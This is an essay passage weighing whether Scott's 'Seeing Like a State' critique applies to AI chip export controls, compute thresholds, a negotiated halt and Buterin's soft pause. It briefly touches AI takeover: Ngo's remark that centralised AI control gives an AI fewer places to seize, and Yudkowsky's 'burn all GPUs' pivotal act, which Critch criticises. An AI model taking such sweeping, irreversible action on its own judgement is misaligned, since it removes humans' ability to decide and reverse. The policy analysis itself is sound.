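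The list's removal shows how easily one government can undo a ranking it imposed alone, but it did not make countries equal. In the same week, Trump visited the Gulf and announced plans for a huge AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, which had been in the middle tier. Later that year, the Commerce Department approved large sales to Emirati and Saudi companies. Access now depended on a bargain with Washington. That suited rich governments with something to offer but was probably worse for poorer ones, which had at least known their quota under the framework.

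In November 2026 BIS brought back a country list, and it now requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. National Law Review notes that the agency can add more. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, so an American firm's data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence as long as someone reports the shipments, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them. The five countries are on the list because of what private traders might do there, but import restrictions could affect their whole economies.

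A treaty would probably fix the ranking of states more firmly than any of this. The MIRI draft's governing council would start with the United States and China, but both would have to stop training. That makes the draft fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five nuclear powers from its ban on nuclear weapons. Everyone else, however, would live under rules that two governments supervise. If other countries came to resent that, they could, like India, stay outside or wait until they were too important to ignore.

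### Who can resist

The last two of Scott's conditions for a disaster were an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. Lesotho's government in the 1970s had overridden an election but could not protect its own fence. Neither condition holds for the American and European controls on AI. Nvidia and foreign governments helped bring down the tier rule within four months, European judges can overturn the Commission's fines, and China can retaliate against American companies.

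China is a harder case because its government is authoritarian and its companies have little independent power to oppose controls that Beijing wants. If the United States and China agreed on a halt, Chinese officials would presumably enforce it with methods that an American court would stop. A treaty's wording could limit what inspectors did in China, as the Additional Protocol does, but not what Chinese police did to Chinese researchers.

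People also have less power to resist a foreign government's rules than their own government's. A data-centre owner in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can't vote against an American president or count on a court in Washington to review a licence decision. The owner can, though, send BIS comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

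## Whether side effects are enough to make the critique apply

No American official set out to change how people in Johor do business. BIS wanted to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but a Malaysian data-centre owner who has no part in that quarrel now has to find out who its customers belong to. People who use Scott's book against technical controls usually have cases like this in mind. Their argument has four steps:

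1. A control on AI hardware changes how people outside its target live and work.
2. Its designers act on a simplified picture, such as chip performance or training compute, which leaves those people out.
3. Scott's critique explains the harm that states do when they act on simplified pictures.
4. So Scott's critique applies to the control.

The record of chip controls supports the first step for a few industries but not for whole societies. Even if a stronger control would reorder social life on a large scale, the conclusion would still depend on the third step, which stretches Scott's explanation to cover harm that nobody planned. The critique would also apply only in the mildest sense, as a warning of unseen harms.

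### Every policy has side effects

In a 1936 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton explained why purposive action has unanticipated consequences. People act on incomplete knowledge, and they assume that whatever worked last time will work again. Sometimes they want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. A public prediction can even change the behaviour it describes and so turn out false. These problems can affect anyone, not only states or planners. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences must be bad.

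If Merton was right, almost every law has side effects. If side effects were enough to condemn chip controls, they would also be enough to condemn seat belt laws.

The economist Albert Hirschman showed how easily people make the charge. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, sorted the arguments that opponents had used against reform since the French Revolution into three kinds. All of them turn up in the debate about AI chips:

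- **Perversity.** The reform will bring about the opposite of what it aims at. Critics of the chip controls say that they will make China's chip industry stronger.
- **Futility.** The reform will change nothing that matters. Smugglers will get the chips anyway.
- **Jeopardy.** The reform will endanger something people won earlier. Controls will cost America its lead, or scientists their freedom to publish.

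Hirschman thought perverse effects did occur, but far less often than people claimed. A perverse effect is an extreme case of an unintended consequence. More often, a side effect cancels only some of the benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, for example, but they are unlikely to increase the total number of deaths.

He also showed that believing in a perverse effect too readily can do harm. In the 1790s English parishes began to top up low farm wages. Critics said this relief encouraged idleness and so created the poverty it was meant to cure. In 1834 Parliament accepted their case and confined relief to workhouses, which officials made harsh to keep people away. Protests and riots followed, and Charles Dickens attacked the system in *Oliver Twist*. The experience discredited the perverse-effect argument in England for a long time.

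Hirschman had seen the same way of thinking in Colombia, where most accounts claimed that a 1936 law meant to turn tenants into owners had only made landlords evict them. When he went through the historical record, he found the law had done a fair amount of good.

So the argument from side effects proves too much as it stands. But Scott's claim is narrower than Merton's. Merton explains why people fail to foresee a consequence, while Scott also explains why officials can keep missing it for years after it begins. Seat belts and the French window tax show the difference. Road-safety officials count deaths, so if belted drivers crashed more often, the extra deaths would appear in the officials' own figures. French assessors counted doors and windows, so their records could show that a dark, damp house owed less tax, but not that the people inside were getting ill.

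Scott's critique seems to apply to a side effect when officials do not count it, and especially when people cause it by adapting to what officials do count.

Some effects of the chip controls pass the test and others don't. Nvidia adapted to the rule by selling chips with slower links, but it sold them openly, and BIS closed that gap within a year. It was much harder to notice that some American suppliers had dropped lawful Chinese customers. A company needs no licence to stop selling, so licence records would not show these decisions, and it took economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to measure the effect.

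### Scott chose failures

Scott chose schemes that had failed, as his subtitle (*How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*) indicates, so his cases can't show how often state schemes fail.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, the blogger Scott Alexander's reply to the economist Glen Weyl, makes this objection by describing successful policies in the terms people usually reserve for projects like Brasília. Officials in nineteenth-century England forced smallpox vaccination on the public despite protest rallies of tens of thousands. American judges overturned the school arrangements of thousands of communities to end segregation, and the government sent troops when local people resisted. Army planners laid a grid of numbered motorways over the country. Alexander suspects that Scott's disasters may be interesting because they are unusual.

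He also thinks that "technocracy" lumps together several separate questions:

- Did somebody plan the system, or did it grow?
- Does a fixed rule decide, or human judgement?
- How democratic is the government behind it?
- Do experts or the public choose the policy?
- Do the people it affects have a say?

American chip controls fit Scott's critique only in part. Officials planned them, experts wrote them and an elected government issued them. They combine a performance formula with case-by-case licensing. Anyone may comment on a draft, but foreign companies have no vote.

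There is no complete list of state schemes, so neither Scott nor Alexander can say what share of them fail. The objection therefore weakens the claim that controls on AI will fail because schemes of this kind generally fail.

The success of some schemes does much less to weaken the warning about unseen harms, because successful schemes can cause those too. Alexander's own account of the American motorways is an example. When protests were strong enough to stop a road, the government moved it to an area with less political influence. The network got built, but the people least able to object lost their neighbourhoods. Vaccination went better in the end, partly because Parliament let English parents claim an exemption on grounds of conscience from 1898. The country still got rid of smallpox.

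Alexander's defence of fixed rules is a more serious challenge to Scott. He argues that mechanical rules are deliberately restrictive, so that officials have less room to favour their friends and anyone can check their work. A formula that divides a state into compact electoral districts might do worse than a panel of wise and impartial people, but real panels tend to draw districts that keep their own party in power.

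The same is true of a compute threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is crude, but it applies equally to French and American companies. An official who approves chip buyers one at a time can consider each case in much more detail, but can also be much less fair. A state simplification can therefore protect people from unfair treatment by the state that uses it.

How far we should trust such a rule depends on whether anyone has tested it. Alexander cites research in which a simple formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors, and usually better than doctors who combined the formula with their own judgement. Researchers could show this because they had correct diagnoses to check the results against. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check a compute threshold against, so the claim that it beats expert judgement is still a guess.

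### Uncontrolled AI reorders society too

Society would change even without a chip control. Scott gives this objection some support in his introduction, where he calls global capitalism perhaps the most powerful force for homogenisation of his day and adds that the state may sometimes defend local variety against it. He objected to markets because they reduce quality to quantity through prices, so that money counts rather than people. On this view, a government that slowed down AI companies might be protecting the things he valued.

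The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade (2023) apply Scott's ideas to software in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, which compares machine learning with bureaucracy. Both sort people into categories so that someone can act on them. Machine learning makes much finer categories and revises them continually. But people could usually see a bureaucrat's categories, and so could resent them, argue with them or try to escape them.

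Farrell and Fourcade's best example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, many lenders refused to lend in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. It was plainly racist, and anybody with a map could see it. After Congress banned that kind of discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores, and some later models used signals as weak as how much charge a person usually keeps in their phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities survived but became harder to find. People denied a loan because of their phone battery are unlikely to find out, let alone organise with others in the same position.

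They were writing about algorithms that sort people, not the largest AI models, though many of the same companies build both. A compute threshold looks rather democratic by comparison, because the number is in a public law and critics have attacked it in detail since lawmakers proposed it.

This objection relies on comparing states with markets, a comparison DeLong rejects. He called Scott's claim that market standardisation has the same faults as state planning "at best undemonstrated". Plant breeders did develop a tough, rather tasteless tomato that machines could pick, but people bought it by choice, because it was cheap. DeLong also thought that practical skill was thriving inside large companies. A supermarket cashier, for example, learns the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan. He argued that a firm that tries to manage without such skills loses business to firms that value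 them. A state has no such competitor within its own borders.

AI may weaken DeLong's reassurance, because developers hope to automate much of workers' skill. In *High Modernism made our world*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell asks whether machine learning can capture some tacit knowledge better than old-fashioned rules could, and leaves the question open. If it can, firms will need their workers' know-how less, and the market will do less to protect it.

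Being able to refuse a purchase, as in DeLong's tomato example, also protects only the buyer. An illustrator can lose clients to an image generator without having bought anything. If the people who fear a catastrophe are right, the decisions of a few developers could affect everyone.

The objection about uncontrolled AI is a good one, but it supports chip controls less than it seems to. Halting frontier training would not undo the effects of models that companies already sell. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running these models under supervision, so lenders and employers could still use them to sort people. A control can also do harm even when the alternative is harmful. But anyone who counts the side effects of a control has to count the side effects of doing without it as well. Scott asked for much the same when he wrote that ordinary state interventions call for a judicious weighing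 of benefits against costs.

Farrell thinks Scott gave little help with that weighing. Scott accepted, a little grudgingly, that modern life depends on large states and long-distance markets, and he valued democracy as a check on bureaucratic excess. But he never worked out a general alternative as convincing as his criticism. Someone choosing between an export rule and an unregulated AI industry can find objections to both in his book, but no way to decide between them.

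### A side effect is not a design

Officials in Tanzania told five million farmers and their families where to live, whereas the data-centre owner in Johor is free to use everything they know about the local market to decide what to do next. The owner can turn away Chinese customers, buy chips that contain no American technology or go into another business.

Scott argues that planners failed because they replaced practical knowledge with their own rules. People who only have to adapt to a restriction still use their practical knowledge, so a side effect is generally less stifling than a planner's design. Of the four objections, this one is the strongest reason to exempt technical controls from his critique.

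But when officials design an outcome, someone checks the result. An official who moves farmers into a village has some reason to visit it, if only to report progress. The German foresters measured their timber and eventually noticed that the second crop of spruce was worse than the first. An official who stops a shipment has no such reason to check on the people affected two or three transactions later. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol were not trying to create an HFC industry, so their treaty set no limit on HFCs, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on one.

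Governments could reduce this problem fairly cheaply. They could pay a statistical office, separate from the agency that issues the licences, to measure what happens to the companies, universities and countries affected by a control. They could also write the control so that it lapses after a few years unless legislators renew it, which would give someone a reason to read the figures. Officials could take both steps without foreseeing the side effects.

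After a while, officials also can no longer call the side effects accidental. By November 2026 BIS had four years of evidence about how companies in third countries reacted to its rules, and it chose to regulate those companies directly. When Congress made pharmacists keep logbooks, it was prescribing what shopkeepers had to do. The MIRI draft's ban on some kinds of research is a deliberate rule about how researchers may work, not a side effect of counting chips. So the distinction between side effects and design protects a control from Scott's critique only while the control stays narrow, because officials who widen it are doing a good deal of what Scott's planners did.

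The third step of the argument is therefore too broad, but a narrower version holds up. Scott's critique applies to a technical control when its harms fall outside what officials count, or when officials can enforce it only by prescribing how people work. The critique matters most when the people harmed can't get the harm corrected.

### Whether controls on AI could backfire

People who work on AI disagree about how likely this is. Some think drastic controls would leave the world worse off than no controls, the kind of argument Hirschman called the perversity thesis.

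The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a conditional version of this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and to remain under human control. They argue that if they are right, drastic measures to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. They would rather governments invested in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider it infeasible and probably counterproductive to keep AI in a few hands.

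*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls such a policy brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If the chokepoint fails, no other defence remains, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The essay also warns that governments that neglect resilience now may have to take more burdensome and less effective measures later.

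Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, quotes their three marks of an extraordinary intervention. Such an intervention restricts people because of harms that are anticipated but not yet demonstrated, limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. Downes also quotes the main objection they consider, that resilience requires action and money from many more people than non-proliferation does.

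That objection is a problem for the argument from side effects. To become resilient, hospitals, banks, water companies and laboratories would all have to change how they work, which would reorder society far more than a limit on chips. Yet resilience fits Scott's advice better than a chip limit does, because a hospital's own staff would decide how to protect the hospital. So whether his critique applies to a measure can't depend only on how much the measure changes people's lives.

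Resilience depends on society getting a chance to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will, because they doubt that any AI system will suddenly escape human control. The MIRI team expects no recovery from the first serious failure, so nobody could build up resilience to it. The two sides disagree much more about AI than about government.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts concentrated power but supports a hardware control under some conditions. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) proposes starting with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. He would add what he calls a soft pause, which would slow down industrial AI hardware around the world, only if liability proved too weak. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI*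 quotes his aim of being able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

Under his version, large AI chips would need permission at regular intervals from several international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each permission would cover every chip or none, so the people in charge could not keep their own side's machines running while stopping a rival's. They also would not need to know what any laboratory was doing. This applies Alexander's argument for mechanical rules to chips.

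The all-or-nothing rule protects people from favouritism by treating them all alike, but this also means that a hospital that depended on those chips would lose them along with the laboratories training frontier models, unless someone had planned for it. Buterin's limit of one or two years makes this easier to accept, and officials could restore the chips if the pause turned out to be a mistake.

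Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, issued a warning to people who share his worries about AI. In a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, he told them that their movement now had enough influence to do great harm by accident. He compared it to the environmental movement. In his view, environmentalists made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power and held up clean energy by making it easy to delay construction. He then listed ways in which advocates of AI safety might do something similar:

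- Restrictions on open models could slow down research into how AI systems work.
- Central control over AI could make it easier for an AI system to seize power, since there would be fewer places to take over.
- Badly designed regulation could get in the way of companies that want to adopt safety techniques.
- Their influence on relations between the United States and China might turn out to be harmful.

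Ngo sensibly told his audience to believe him about 80 per cent as strongly as he put it. Reactors became expensive for many reasons besides protest, and he conceded that environmentalists had helped to pay for the development of solar power. His list for AI consists of possibilities, without evidence of how likely each one is. Still, Hirschman's suspicions don't fit him very well. They were about people who accepted a reform's goal because attacking it openly was too risky. Ngo shares the goal, and he wanted his audience to think harder about politics and be ready to adapt, not to give up.

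In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the book that grew out of his lecture, Hirschman also criticised progressives who claim that only immediate action can prevent disaster. Many supporters of a halt to AI make this argument. He recommended assuming that action and inaction each carry dangers, and looking for both.

### Four measures compared

The measures that governments and researchers have proposed differ a great deal on the points that decide whether Scott's critique applies.

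| | Chip export controls | Reporting above a compute threshold | Negotiated halt (MIRI draft) | Disabling the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it targets** | Sales of advanced chips to rival countries, and now rented computing | Developers of the largest models | Large training runs, and research that would make them cheaper | All AI hardware |
| **What officials must see** | Buyers, their owners and data-centre customers | Training records, test results and incidents | Every cluster above 16 H100s, chip factories and some researchers | Where the chips are, and little else |
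| **Does it prescribe an end state?** | No | No | In part: nobody builds superintelligence, and some research stops | No, and nothing is in place for what follows |
| **Who can resist** | American companies and foreign governments; foreign firms only weakly | Developers, through courts and legislators | Governments that refuse to join; researchers in democracies | Nobody, until it has happened |
| **Can people correct it?** | Officials can rewrite the rule quickly, but rivals' plans last longer | Easily, as the American repeal showed | Thresholds can move, but a mistake could last for years | No, except by making the chips again |

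Reporting duties give very little ground for a critique like Scott's. Officials learn more about a few large companies, which can defend themselves, and a government that regrets the duties can drop them.

Scott's critique partly applies to export controls, and it has come to apply more as BIS has widened them. Their best protection against perverse effects is that officials revise them often. Hirschman thought such effects were unlikely to be common where governments make policy in small, repeated steps, because each decision can take account of the results of the last one. Several rounds of revision have given BIS chances to notice its mistakes, though some of those revisions widened the rules.

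A negotiated halt would need far more information about society than the other three. It would come closest to Scott's first condition for disaster, the administrative ordering of society, and in an authoritarian member state it could also meet the last two. But governments would have to bargain over it first. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, it would use an undemonstrated danger to justify restricting people who had done no harm, but a treaty that legislatures had ratified would not bypass normal government.

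Disabling the world's AI chips would need almost no legibility, yet it is the most dangerous of the four measures. Whoever did it would not have to register, count or classify anybody and would have no plan for a better society, so the first two of Scott's conditions would be missing. Those conditions were meant to explain how planners ruin the societies they try to improve, and they fit this case badly. His advice to take small, reversible steps fits much better, because disabling the chips would be one enormous, irreversible step.

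The idea is best known from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. In 2022 he used the example of burning all GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, to explain what he called a pivotal act, an action taken with the help of a powerful AI that would prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic one. He said he did not advocate burning GPUs. He chose the example to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and he thought any plan that would work was too far outside acceptable politics to discuss in public.

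Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that same year to laboratories planning such an act. He argued that a company that meant to shut down everyone else's projects by force would frighten its rivals and their governments, who would then race harder and trust it less. He also argued that its staff would find it hard to think clearly while preparing to impose their will on the world. He did not deny that somebody might have to stop dangerous AI projects, but he thought a laboratory that could demonstrate the danger should convince outside institutions and leave any enforcement to them.

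The harm Critch described would start long before anyone touched a chip, because other people would respond to the intention. Yudkowsky answers that governments will not act in time. If he is right about the danger and about governments, Scott's exception for imminent catastrophe might cover even this. But a few people would be deciding for everybody that the exception applied, with no vote beforehand and no way for anyone else to reverse the decision. Scott did not say who should judge when a catastrophe is close enough.
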